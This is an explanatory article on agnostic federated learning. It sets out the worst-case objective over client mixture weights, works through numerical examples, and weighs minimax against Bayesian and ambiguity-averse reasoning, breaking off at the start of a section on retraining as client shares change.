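# Agnostic federated learning and robustness to unknown mixtures of client populations

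## Federated learning and the unknown mix of clients

Agnostic federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties when nobody knows in what proportions those parties will use the finished model. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh of Google Research proposed it in *Agnostic Federated Learning* (2019) as a change to ordinary federated learning, which trains for the mix of data at hand and can produce a model that works badly for some later users. The agnostic version aims for the best possible worst-case result over a range of mixes.

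Ordinary federated learning dates from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), who coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. What people type and photograph on their phones is excellent training data for a keyboard or photo app, but it is private and there is a lot of it. The researchers therefore left the data on the phones and sent the model there instead. Each phone improves a copy of the model on its own data and returns only the changes. A *client* is any device, person or institution that holds its own training data in this way, and a central server coordinates the clients. By 2019, according to Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Google used the method widely in its Gboard phone keyboard, and Apple used it for its QuickType keyboard and for recognizing the phrase "Hey Siri".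 These models are small. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, put the practical limit at millions of parameters, compared with hundreds of billions in large language models.

### One round of training

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. It repeats the same round many times:

1. The server picks a random batch of clients.
2. It sends each of them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters.
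3. Each client improves its copy on its own data. It takes a handful of examples, measures the model's error on them, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and goes on to the next handful.
4. Each client sends back its new parameters and the number of examples it used.
5. The server averages the returned parameters, weighting each client by its number of examples. The average is the model for the next round.

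To illustrate the last step, suppose one phone trains on 300 sentences and returns the value 2.0 for some parameter, and another trains on 100 sentences and returns 4.0. The weights are the phones' shares of the 400 sentences, 0.75 and 0.25, so the new value is 0.75 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 4.0 = 2.5. An unweighted average would give 3.0.

The repeated local steps reduce communication, which is scarce when clients are phones. On a next-word prediction task built from 10 million social-network posts, McMahan and colleagues needed 820 rounds to reach 10.5% accuracy when each client took a single step per round, and 35 with FedAvg.

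*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the federated learning system that Google ran in production. A next-word model for Gboard, with about 1.4 million parameters, trained for 3,000 rounds over five days on data from 1.5 million users. Between 6% and 10% of phones dropped out of a typical round, so the server invited 30% more than it needed. It then ignored the slowest to respond, which affects whose data the model learns from.

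### Loss

A *data distribution* gives the probability of each possible example. For a keyboard, an example consists of the words so far and the word the person typed next. Two people have different distributions if one writes mostly about football and the other mostly about work.

A *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the model is on one example. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its loss is usually *cross-entropy*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. If that probability is 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, about 1.39. At 0.5 the loss is about 0.69, and at 1 it is zero.

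The *expected loss* is the average loss over the whole distribution, including examples nobody has collected. Developers care about this loss but can never measure it exactly. The *empirical loss* is the average over the examples they have, and they train the model to lower it in the hope that the expected loss will fall too.

### Mixtures and the simplex

The agnostic framework considers several sources of data, each with its own distribution, and calls each source a *domain*. A domain can be a single client or data pooled from many clients, such as everyone who writes Argentine Spanish. A population of users is a *mixture* of domains. Its *mixture weights*, written λ, are non-negative numbers, one per domain, that sum to 1. For example, λ₁ = 0.7 means that 70% of the examples come from domain 1. The set of all possible weights is the *simplex*. For two domains it is a line segment with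 a single-domain population at each end, and for three it is a triangle with a single-domain population at each corner.

The loss of a model $h$ on a mixture is the weighted average of its losses on the domains:

$$L_\lambda(h) = \sum_k \lambda_k L_k(h)$$

Suppose a model has a loss of 1.0 on domain A and 2.0 on domain B. If A supplies 90% of the examples, the average loss is 1.1. If A supplies only 10%, the same model has an average loss of 1.9.

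### The pooled mixture

To train anything, a developer has to fix the weights. FedAvg fixes them without any decision on the developer's part. McMahan and colleagues wrote the quantity to minimize as

$$f(w) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w)$$

where $w$ stands for the model's parameters, $F_k$ is the empirical loss on client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of examples that client holds and $n$ is the total. This is a mixture with λₖ = nₖ/n, the *pooled mixture*: the one that results from tipping all the data into a single heap. A client with ten times the data counts ten times as much.

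Weighting each client by the amount of data it happens to hold is a reasonable default, and the resulting distribution is the right target if the model's future users resemble the pooled data. But the weights don't depend on who will use the model. Mohri and colleagues ask why the model should be trained for this distribution, and whether developers expect to see it once the model is in use.

The original papers use the term "uniform distribution" in two ways. Mohri and colleagues use it for the pooled mixture, because every example counts equally. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (Ro, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses it for a formula in which every client counts equally, however much data it has. The two agree only when all clients hold the same amount of data.

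### A few institutions or millions of phones

Who the clients are determines what a mixture weight can apply to. In the *cross-silo* setting, the clients are organizations, such as hospitals that want a shared diagnostic model or banks that want a shared fraud detector. Avent and colleagues say there are typically 2 to 100 of them. They are almost always online, the server can identify each one, and each can take part in every round. It is natural to treat each institution as its own domain and to give one more weight than the others.

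In the *cross-device* setting, the clients are up to 10 billion phones or other gadgets, and only a fraction are available at any moment. The server has no identifiers to address a particular phone, and most phones take part in training a given model at most once. A separate weight for each phone would be based on a few hundred examples, so Ro and colleagues group phones into domains by location, or group the data by the app in which people typed it. The interview study *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) notes that the best-known production systems are cross-device. Most of the evidence for differences between training and use also comes from phones.

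### The expensive-phone example

Mohri and colleagues illustrate the danger with two kinds of phone. Most of the training data comes from expensive phones, and 70% of their owners are software engineers or other technical people. The small remainder comes from other phones, and only 5% of their owners are technical. (The paper assigns the 5% to non-technical users, evidently by mistake.) Most phones in the wider market are the cheaper kind, so a model trained mainly on data from technical people is used mainly by non-technical people.

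The paper gives no sizes for the two groups, so suppose, for illustration, that expensive phones supply 90% of the training data but make up 10% of the phones in use. The technical share of the training data is then 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 63.5%. Among the model's users it is 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 11.5%.

Both populations are mixtures of the same two domains and differ only in their weights, a kind of change the agnostic framework can handle. It cannot account for people who are missing from the data altogether, since no weighting of the two phone types yields a population that is less than 5% technical.

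### Why training and use come apart

Google's system trains on a phone only when the phone is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as home wi-fi, which mostly means at night. Bonawitz and colleagues found that, in a largely American population, four times as many phones took part at the daily peak as at the low point. They also point out that in some countries most people rarely have an unmetered connection. These people can still use the keyboard, which requires none of these conditions.

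The phones that train a federated model can differ from the population its developers intended. In *Applied Federated Learning*, Yang, Andrew and colleagues (2018) trained a small model to decide when the Gboard keyboard should offer a search suggestion. They meant to train it on users in the United States and Canada, and selected phones by language setting. But many phones in India ship with the setting for American English, so Indian phones did much of the training during the American day, when few American phones were charging. The model's measured loss rose each day and fell each night as training alternated between the two groups.

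In the same project, the model raised the rate at which people clicked on suggestions by less in live use than the training metrics predicted. At one model setting, the predicted rise was 17.40% and the live test found 14.52%. At a stricter setting, the figures were 42.19% and 33.95%. Yang and colleagues suggest several causes. Training required 2 GB of memory while the released model ran on every phone, and a round could close once 80% of the selected phones had responded, which favored newer phones on good connections. They did not test the causes separately, and the lag between training and release may account for part of the gap. The live test used the same language rule and so could also include the Indian phones, which limits how much of the gap they explain.

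Uneven data volumes also have two opposing effects on the mix of clients. Weighting by number of examples favors heavy users, but their phones take longer to finish, so a server that stops waiting once it has enough answers will drop them more often. Avent and colleagues list both effects, and it is impossible to know which is larger in a given system without measuring.

Even the pooled mixture is an idealization, because the server averages only the clients that report back. Rahimi and Kalogerias (2026) showed in *FedeRage* that FedAvg then minimizes a weighted average of the clients' losses, with each client's weight proportional to how often it gets through. Their result assumes a convex loss (one with no false minima) and a plain average of whatever arrives. In their small demonstration with five clients, three reached the server with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.05, and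 the model fitted the frequent three at the expense of the others.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Japanese keyboard model that Google trained for 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, 8.5 million (23.9%) contributed, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one task but never finished one. Phones that were available more often, or at hours when fewer phones were available, were more likely to be selected.

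Google's replacement system removes much of that skew. Phones upload encrypted examples once, to server hardware that decrypts them only for programs published in advance, and training then samples evenly from all the uploads. For the Japanese model, phones sent 17.8 million uploads in about six days. (Raw data leaves the phone in encrypted form, and Google has redefined federated learning around the client's control over its data to allow this.) But only phones that are on wi-fi, plugged in and sufficiently charged are still available, and developers cannot tell who will be typing next year by sampling last month's phones evenly. The mixture weights can change after training if a company launches in a new country or a feature built for office workers becomes popular with teenagers.

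It is less clear how much harm this does. Bonawitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they had not seen biased participation cause problems in practice. Google tests each new model on live users before release, and they expected such a test to expose an inferior one. That is evidence, though they added that the answer probably depends on the application and the population. A live test can also easily miss this problem if it reports averages. A group that makes up 3% of the test population can fare much worse while the average barely changes, and if that group later grows to 30%, the old test result no longer applies.

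### What "agnostic" means here

Mohri and colleagues use "agnostic" to mean that the developer does not know the mixture weights. The developer has data from every domain and knows that the future population will be some mixture of those domains. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) still uses this set-up, assuming that the true population is a mixture of the clients' distributions with unknown weights.

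Learning theory had used "agnostic" in a different sense since the early 1990s. Much of the earlier theory assumed that some rule in a known, simple family labels every example correctly, and the task was to find it. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1992) dropped this assumption in *Toward efficient agnostic learning*. They explained the name by saying that designers of learning algorithms "give up the belief that Nature" has a simple or succinct explanation. An agnostic learner in this sense tries to do nearly as well as the best available rule, however bad that rule is, and it may know exactly which population it will face.

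Rahimi and Kalogerias use "agnostic" in another sense, to mean that the server has no information about how likely each client is to take part in training. They point out that the 2019 framework assumes the server can call on every client and give it any weight.

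## The agnostic loss

A developer who does not know the mixture weights can judge a model by the mixture on which it does worst. Mohri and colleagues have the developer choose a *mixture set*, written Λ, which contains every mixture the model should be able to cope with. It can be the whole simplex or a part of it. The *agnostic loss* of a model $h$ is its largest expected loss over the mixtures in that set:

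$$L_\Lambda(h) = \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \sum_k \lambda_k L_k(h)$$

Training then looks for the model with the smallest agnostic loss, $h_\Lambda = \arg\min_h L_\Lambda(h)$.

The model from the earlier example has a loss of 1.0 on domain A and 2.0 on domain B. A second model has losses of 1.4 and 1.5. If A supplies 90% of the training data, the average losses are 1.1 and 1.41, so pooled training favors the first model. The agnostic losses over the whole simplex are 2.0 and 1.5, so agnostic training favors the second.

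The agnostic loss is an upper bound on a model's average loss over any mixture of the client populations. The second model's average loss cannot exceed 1.5 as long as the users are some mixture of A and B, and the developer doesn't have to specify how likely any mixture is.

For training, the paper also defines an empirical version, which replaces each $L_k(h)$ with the average loss on the sample from domain $k$. These averages determine the empirical loss on every mixture, so the developer does not need a sample from each one.

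### Why only the extreme points matter

The mixture set usually contains infinitely many mixtures, but finding the worst one is easy. For a fixed model, the domain losses are constants, so the loss on a mixture is linear in the weights. Moving a weight of 0.1 from domain A to domain B changes the loss by 0.1 times the difference between the two domain losses, whatever the starting mixture. If B has the higher loss, moving weight from A to B raises the average, and the maximum lies where the mixture set allows no further move that increases the loss.

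An *extreme point* of a set is a point that does not lie between two others in the set. Suppose the developer is sure that A's share will be between 0.3 and 0.6. The first model's loss, 2 − λ_A, is then largest at the extreme point λ_A = 0.3, where it is 1.7.

Over the full simplex, the extreme points are the corners, where one domain has all the weight. The agnostic loss is then the loss on the worst domain:

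$$L_\Lambda(h) = \max_k L_k(h)$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) use the same step in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* for *group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimization), which has the same objective but keeps all the data in one place. *A Unified Framework for Fair and Personalized Decentralized Learning under Communication Constraints* (2026) applies the step to a system in which every client has its own model instead of sharing one, and the worst mixture again puts all its weight on the client with the highest loss.

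Linearity also means that replacing Λ with its *convex hull*, which consists of the mixtures in Λ and all averages of them, leaves the agnostic loss unchanged, as Mohri and colleagues conclude. The loss on an average of mixtures is the average of their losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A model that does well on two mixtures therefore also does well on every mixture between them.

None of this protects against errors in the domain losses themselves, which can be large when a client has little data. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* therefore takes the worst case over both the mixtures and a set of distributions near each client's data, where "near" means that turning one distribution into the other requires moving little probability over short distances. The objective is still linear in the mixture weights, so its maximum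 over the full simplex is the highest of the clients' own worst-case losses.

### A two-domain example

Mohri and colleagues prove with a minimal example that pooled training can miss the best agnostic loss by a fixed amount. There is one possible input, and the label is 0 or 1. The label is always 1 in domain 1 and is 1 half the time in domain 2. Both domains supply the same amount of data, and the mixture set contains the two single-domain populations (or, equivalently, the whole simplex).

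With only one input, a model is a single number: the probability $p$ that it gives to label 1. Its cross-entropy losses on the two domains, in natural logarithms, are

$$L_1(p) = -\ln p, \qquad L_2(p) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-p)$$

In the pooled mixture, label 1 has a share of ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. The pooled loss is therefore −¾ ln p − ¼ ln(1 − p). Its slope is zero when 3(1 − p) = p, so pooled training gives label 1 probability p = ¾ and label 0 probability ¼. The loss on domain 1 is ln(4/3), or 0.288. The loss on domain 2 is ½ ln 4 + ½ ln(4/3) = ln(4/√3), or 0.837, which is the pooled model's agnostic loss.

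To find the agnostic solution, compare the two losses at each value of $p$. Domain 2 has the higher loss when p is above ½, and its loss falls as p comes down towards ½. Domain 1 has the higher loss when p is below ½, and its loss falls as p goes up towards ½. The larger of the two is therefore smallest at p = ½, where both equal ln 2, or 0.693. (The printed proof has two slips: it attaches one of domain 1's probabilities to domain 2, and its last inequality should give a lower bound of 2 where it has an upper bound of ½. The result stands.)

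| Training | Probability of label 1 | Loss on domain 1 | Loss on domain 2 | Worst loss | Average over the pooled mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.562 |
| Agnostic | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The worst loss falls by ln(4/√3) − ln 2 = ln(2/√3), about 0.144. More data would not close this gap, because the calculation already uses the true distributions. Collecting more data in the same proportions would only bring the pooled model closer to ¾.

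The paper does not calculate the downside of this improvement, but the last column follows from the same numbers. The average loss over the pooled mixture rises by 0.131, from 0.562 to 0.693. Domain 1 accounts for the whole rise, since its loss goes up by 0.405 while domain 2's goes down by 0.144. The agnostic model also gives both labels the same probability, so it no longer predicts anything. Whether that is a good trade depends on which populations the developer expects to encounter.

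The size of the gap depends partly on the equal split of the data between the two domains. If domain 1 supplied 90% of the data, pooled training would give label 1 a probability of 0.95, and the loss on domain 2 would be −½ ln(0.95 × 0.05), about 1.52, more than twice the agnostic solution's 0.693. As domain 1's share approaches 100%, the pooled model's worst loss grows without limit.

The other is that the input does not reveal the domain, so one prediction has to serve both. Suppose each input also carried a label such as the phone's language setting, which differed between the domains. A model could then assign label 1 probability 1 in domain 1 and ½ in domain 2, with losses of 0 and 0.693. Pooled training would find this model, and no model has a lower worst-domain loss, because the two labels are equally likely in domain 2. Agnostic training helps when domains conflict and the model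 either cannot tell them apart or is too small to treat them differently.

### The game and the minimax theorem

Mohri and colleagues describe agnostic training as a game between two players. A learner chooses the model to make the loss small, and an adversary, which they call nature, chooses the mixture weights to make it large. The adversary represents the maximum in the formula and need not correspond to a real opponent.

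The agnostic loss assumes that the learner moves first and the adversary responds. In the reverse order, the adversary would commit to a mixture and the learner would choose the best model for it. The learner cannot be worse off for knowing the mixture, so

$$\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \min_h L_\lambda(h) \;\le\; \min_h \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} L_\lambda(h)$$

The minimax and maximin losses can differ. Suppose only two models are available, and model A has losses of 0 and 1 on the two domains while model B has losses of 1 and 0. If the learner goes first, the adversary puts all the weight on the domain where the chosen model fails, and the loss is 1. If the adversary goes first, the learner picks the model with zero loss on the more heavily weighted domain, and the loss is at most 0.5.

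A *minimax theorem* gives conditions under which the order of moves makes no difference. John von Neumann proved the first in 1928, for games in which both players may randomize among a finite number of options. In the example above, a learner who tossed a coin between A and B would have an expected loss of 0.5 on either domain, which closes the gap. Maurice Sion extended von Neumann's theorem in 1958 to a much wider class of games, including those whose payoff is convex in the minimizing player's choice and concave in the maximizing player's.

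A loss is *convex* in the model's parameters if a model halfway between two others never has a higher loss than the average of their losses. This holds for logistic regression with cross-entropy loss and for the two-domain example, but not for neural networks in general. *Concave* means the reverse, and a linear function is both, so the adversary's side of the condition holds automatically. The mixture set must also be convex, which can be arranged by replacing it with its convex hull. The other conditions are technical (continuous losses, and closed and bounded sets of models and mixtures), so the only demanding requirement is that the losses and the set of models be convex.

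### The hardest mixture

When the adversary moves first, its best choice is the mixture whose lowest achievable loss is highest, called the *hardest mixture* and written λ*. This mixture can therefore differ from the pooled mixture and from the domain where a particular model has its highest loss.

For convex losses, the agnostic solution also minimizes the loss on the hardest mixture. Sagawa and colleagues prove this for group DRO by way of the minimax theorem. Let $V$ be the value that the two orders of play share. Then

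$$L_{\lambda^*}(h_\Lambda) \;\le\; \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} L_\lambda(h_\Lambda) \;=\; V \;=\; \min_h L_{\lambda^*}(h) \;\le\; L_{\lambda^*}(h_\Lambda)$$

The first inequality holds because λ* is one of the mixtures in the set, and the last because $h_\Lambda$ is one of the available models. The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal. In particular, $h_\Lambda$ achieves the lowest possible loss on λ*.

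Such a pair is a *saddle point*, or equilibrium. If the learner changes the model while the weights stay at λ*, the loss rises or stays the same. If the adversary changes the weights while the model stays at $h_\Lambda$, the loss falls or stays the same. (Mohri and colleagues write that the loss increases in both cases, which cannot be right for a player who is already maximizing it.)

In the two-domain example, the hardest mixture puts all its weight on domain 2. Each row assumes the adversary puts a different weight on domain 2 and the learner responds with the best model for that weight. The paper works out only the weights 0.5 and 1; the other rows use the same formulas.

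| Weight on domain 2 | Best probability of label 1 | Lowest achievable loss on the mixture | That model's loss on its worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.377 | 1.106 |
| 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.562 | 0.837 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.662 | 0.725 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The third column gives the loss the adversary can guarantee by choosing the mixture first, and the fourth gives each model's worst-case loss over mixtures. As the weight on domain 2 grows, the third column rises and the fourth falls until they meet at 0.693.

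Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, analyze such cases in general. If the model can output any probabilities, the lowest cross-entropy it can achieve on a distribution is that distribution's *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability. The hardest member of a closed, convex set of distributions is therefore the one with the highest entropy, and the prediction with the lowest worst-case cross-entropy over the set is that distribution's own probabilities. Domain 2 is the hardest distribution here because it is a fair coin, which has the highest possible entropy for two labels.

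Agnostic training does not always amount to training on the single hardest domain. If domain 2 had label 1 only 40% of the time, the most unpredictable mixture would put a weight of 1/6 on domain 1 and 5/6 on domain 2, which splits the labels evenly. The agnostic solution would still be p = ½, with a worst loss of 0.693. A model trained on domain 2 alone would give label 1 a probability of 0.4, and its loss on domain 1 would be 0.916.

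At the agnostic solution, the hardest mixture gives weight only to domains whose loss equals the maximum, and other domains can have lower losses. For example, if domain 2 had label 1 in 60% of cases, the hardest mixture would again be domain 2 alone. The agnostic solution would be p = 0.6, with a loss of 0.673 on domain 2 and 0.511 on domain 1.

### Training on the hardest mixture

By this result, a developer who knew λ* could solve the worst-case problem by reweighting the data to match λ* and minimizing the average loss. *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026) proposes something close to this. Its method combines several generative models, each trained on one source of data, and produces a hardest mixture as a by-product. Engineers who need a single, faster model could train it on that mixture instead of weighting the sources equally or by size.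 The theorem above does not guarantee that this model will be the agnostic solution, because the weights come from a simplified version of the game and are hardest for the combined system rather than for the single model.

Even when the losses are convex, the agnostic solution may not be the only minimizer on λ*, and some of the rest can do badly on other mixtures. *Generalized quantum Chernoff bound* (2025), a quantum information paper that uses the same minimax machinery, shows that the minimizer belongs to a saddle point if it is unique, and notes that this is generally unclear otherwise.

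In the two-domain example, training only on the hardest mixture λ* can leave a high loss on domain 1. Suppose again that the input reveals the domain. The hardest mixture is still all domain 2, so training on it does not constrain predictions in domain 1. A model that gives label 1 a probability of 0.1 in domain 1 can still minimize the loss on λ*, but its loss on domain 1 is 2.30.

### When the loss is not convex

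For neural networks, there may be no mixture whose best model is the agnostic solution. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which the best compromise has a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights leads to a model with a worst loss of 1.0. The same can happen if we add a model C, with a loss of 0.6 on both domains, to models A and B above. C is then the agnostic solution, since A and B each have a worst loss of 1. But on any mixture, either A or B has a loss of at most 0.5, so no weighting of the data selects C.

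C is still a solution of the game in a weaker sense. Sun and Wei (2022), in *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning*, define a *minimax point* as a model and a mixture where the mixture is the worst one for the model and no other model has a lower worst-case loss. C paired with any mixture meets this definition. A saddle point also requires the model to be the best one for that mixture.

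Słowik and Bottou (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* that part of the equivalence still holds. At any local minimum of the worst-case problem, some mixture's average loss has a slope of zero. That point may not be a minimum of the average, however. If the two domains' loss curves cross while both are bending downwards, the crossing can be the lowest point of their maximum and the highest point of that average.

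Słowik and Bottou also prove a converse. Any local minimum of the loss on any mixture, including the pooled one, is a local minimum of a worst-case problem in which the developer first subtracts a constant from each domain's loss. In the two-domain example, subtracting 0.288 from domain 1's loss and 0.837 from domain 2's makes the pooled model, p = ¾, the worst-case solution. Choosing mixture weights is therefore equivalent to choosing how much loss to tolerate on each domain, and they think the tolerances may be easier to choose sensibly.

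Słowik and Bottou argue that large neural networks are unlikely to run into the troublesome case, because the loss surface along their training paths is nearly flat except in a few directions, where it curves upwards. The usual worst-case algorithms, which adjust mixture weights, would fail in that case anyway. They conclude that, in practice, such algorithms differ little from ordinary training on a well-chosen mixture.

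Sagawa and colleagues stress that the mixture is hard to choose. The right weights depend on the solution, so finding them is no easier than solving the worst-case problem, and simple guesses can do badly. The researchers tested one such guess, equal weights for all groups, on MultiNLI, a dataset in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy on the worst of six groups was 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with equal weights and 77.7% with group DRO. Equal weights appeared to overemphasize the rare group at the expense of the others. Even if a good mixture exists, a developer will usually have to find it during training, by adjusting the weights and the model together.

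## Worst mixture or expected mixture

Finding a good mixture during training is worthwhile only if the worst mixture is the right one to prepare for. Mohri and colleagues argue briefly that it is, because nobody knows the target distribution and minimizing the agnostic loss is therefore the natural method. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data* (2026) reasons similarly. The true client weights would be ideal but are unavailable, so its method allows for every possible set of weights.

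Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The developer has to settle on one model before anyone knows the mixture weights.
2. Whatever the weights turn out to be, they lie in the mixture set Λ.
3. The developer has no probability distribution over the weights that is worth relying on.
4. A loss of a given size is equally bad in every domain.

Each of these fails in some applications, and what the developer should do instead depends on which one fails.

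### Averaging over the unknown weights

A Bayesian would deny that the developer has no usable probabilities. Sales forecasts, last year's users and plain common sense all say something about the weights, and the developer can express this as a *prior*, a probability distribution over λ. The sensible model is then the one with the lowest expected loss under the prior. Because a model's loss on a mixture is linear in the weights,

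$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda\Big[\sum_k \lambda_k L_k(h)\Big] = \sum_k \mathbb{E}[\lambda_k]\, L_k(h) = L_{\bar\lambda}(h)$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the mean of the prior. The expected loss is the loss at the mean mixture, and the spread of the prior drops out.

Three developers face the two-domain example from the previous section, in which label 1 is certain in domain 1 and has probability ½ in domain 2. One is sure that half the users will come from each domain. Another thinks domain 2's share of users is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The third expects all the users to come from a single domain and gives each domain a 50% chance. All three have a mean weight of ½ on domain 2, so they all give label 1 a probability of 0.75 and expect a loss of 0.562. If the third is right that all the users come from one domain, the actual loss will be either 0.288 or 0.837.

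Uncertainty about the mixture is therefore not, by itself, a reason to stop training on one fixed mixture. That mixture need not be the pooled one, since a developer who expects a small domain to grow should give its data more weight.

A Bayesian could also choose the agnostic solution, but only with a very pessimistic prior. If the mean weight on domain 2 is $w$, the best probability for label 1 is $1 - w/2$, which equals the agnostic solution of ½ only when $w = 1$, meaning the Bayesian is certain that every user belongs to domain 2. More generally, when losses are convex, the agnostic solution is a best response to a prior whose mean is the hardest mixture. Statisticians call such a prior the *least favourable distribution*, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry of that name defines as the prior that maximizes the risk.

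The derivation assumes that harm is proportional to the population's average loss. If large losses do disproportionate harm, for instance because people abandon a keyboard once it gets bad enough, the spread of the prior matters again. If the developer who expects a single domain to supply all the users minimizes the expected square of the loss, the best probability for label 1 falls from 0.75 to about 0.67. Higher powers bring it closer to ½, which it reaches only in the limit.

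The Bayesian reply is weakest when the developer has no information about the mixture, because the mean then depends on how someone divided the users into domains. Equal expected shares for two domains give domain 2 a mean weight of ½. If domain 2 is split into two regions that behave identically, equal expected shares for the three domains give the old domain 2 a weight of ⅔, and the best probability for label 1 drops from 0.75 to 0.67, although no user has changed. The split does not affect the worst loss over the full simplex, because adding a copy of a domain cannot change the maximum.

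### Aversion to ambiguity and guarantees

Choosing by the worst case is much older than federated learning. Abraham Wald defined minimax decision rules, which minimize the largest expected loss, in a 1939 paper that also introduced loss functions and Bayes decision rules, according to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*. With utilities in place of losses, the same rule maximizes the minimum utility and is called *maximin*. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, credits it with a vital role in many disciplines since then. Wald thought the rule reasonable when a prior "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter", which is close to the third premise above.

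That doesn't explain why someone without a reliable prior should look at the minimum. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986 working paper, published in a journal in 1989) derives the rule from conditions on a person's preferences. It starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B contains 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. People can win $100 by betting on the color of a ball drawn from either urn. Many are indifferent between the colors but prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability fits this pattern, because both colors in urn B would need a chance below one half.

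Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that such people have a set of priors and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. Someone who thinks urn B holds between 30 and 70 black balls would value a bet on either color at its worst case, a 30% chance of winning.

The theorem concerns *acts*, which are choices whose outcomes depend on the state of the world, and it uses six axioms:

- The person can compare any two acts, and the preferences are transitive.
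- Preferences are continuous, so small enough changes in the odds do not reverse a strict preference.
- An act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall.
- The person is not indifferent between all acts.
- Mixing two acts with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the person prefers (*certainty-independence*).
- If two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either (*uncertainty aversion*).

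The last two axioms distinguish this theory from the usual theory of expected utility. Expected utility has a stronger independence axiom, under which mixing the same third act into two others never changes their ranking, so there is no reason to hedge. Hedging is attractive with urn B because letting a fair coin decide which color to bet on gives exactly a 50% chance of winning, however many balls are black.

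Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when the person ranks acts by their minimum expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors. The preferences determine that set uniquely.

In the agnostic framework, a model is an act, the state is the domain that a user comes from, and the mixture set is the set of priors. Minimizing the agnostic loss then means maximizing the minimum expected utility, where utility is the negative of the loss. The theorem gives this behavior a coherent foundation but does not settle the dispute with the Bayesian, who satisfies all six axioms with a set that contains a single prior. A set with more than one prior requires a strict preference for hedging in at least one case, and a Bayesian sees no reason for such a preference.

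The theorem also allows a compromise between optimizing for the worst mixture and optimizing for the expected one. By the derivation above, a developer who trusts several priors needs only their means. If those means put domain 2's share anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst case is 0.6 and the best probability for label 1 is 0.7. This is much closer to the Bayesian's 0.75 than to the 0.5 that protects against every mixture.

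Another reason to guard against the worst case, whatever one's attitude to uncertainty, is that each client may need the model to work on its own data. Suppose ten hospitals agree to train a shared diagnostic model, each on the condition that it works for its own patients. A low average loss would not satisfy a hospital where the model fails, even if everyone knew the patient numbers in advance. The agnostic loss over the full simplex is the right quantity here because it is the smallest upper bound on loss that the developer could guarantee to all ten.

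### Comparing losses across domains

The hospital case still requires losses to be comparable across domains, and they may not be, because some domains are harder to predict than others. In the two-domain example, no model can get below 0.693 on domain 2, whereas a loss of zero is possible on domain 1. The pooled model's loss is 0.144 above the best achievable on domain 2 and 0.288 above it on domain 1. Agnostic training uses only the raw losses, 0.837 on domain 2 and 0.288 on domain 1, so it helps domain 2. Minimizing the worst-case *regret*, the gap to each domain's best achievable loss, would instead help domain 1 by raising the probability of label 1 from 0.75 to 0.8.

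Raw losses are the better guide if users experience them directly, because a person whose keyboard keeps guessing wrong is no better off if the reason is that their language is hard to predict. They are a poor guide if the high loss is mostly noise, since agnostic training then makes other domains worse for little or no gain. The same loss can also cause different amounts of harm. A wrong next-word suggestion wastes a second, while a missed tumor can be fatal, so a developer who pools such different tasks has to rescale the losses before taking a maximum.

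### Users outside the mixture set

The agnostic loss bounds the average loss only for mixtures in Λ. Mohri and colleagues extend their guarantee to other populations by adding a penalty of M times the ℓ₁ distance between the new population and the nearest mixture in Λ. M is the largest possible loss on one example, and the ℓ₁ distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all examples.

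Suppose 10% of the new users' examples are unlike anything in the training data. The ℓ₁ distance is then 0.2, so the penalty is 0.2M, where M is the maximum loss on any example. A direct calculation gives 0.1M, since only a tenth of the examples are unfamiliar. Cross-entropy has no upper limit unless the model keeps every probability above some floor. With a floor of one in 10,000, M is about 9.2, and the unfamiliar examples could add up to 0.92 to the average loss. A guarantee this loose is of little use, and agnostic training has done nothing to prepare the model for these examples.

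### Updating the model as the shares change

Many developers do not have to keep the same model for long. They can count the users in each domain and retrain with the new weights, without collecting new labels.

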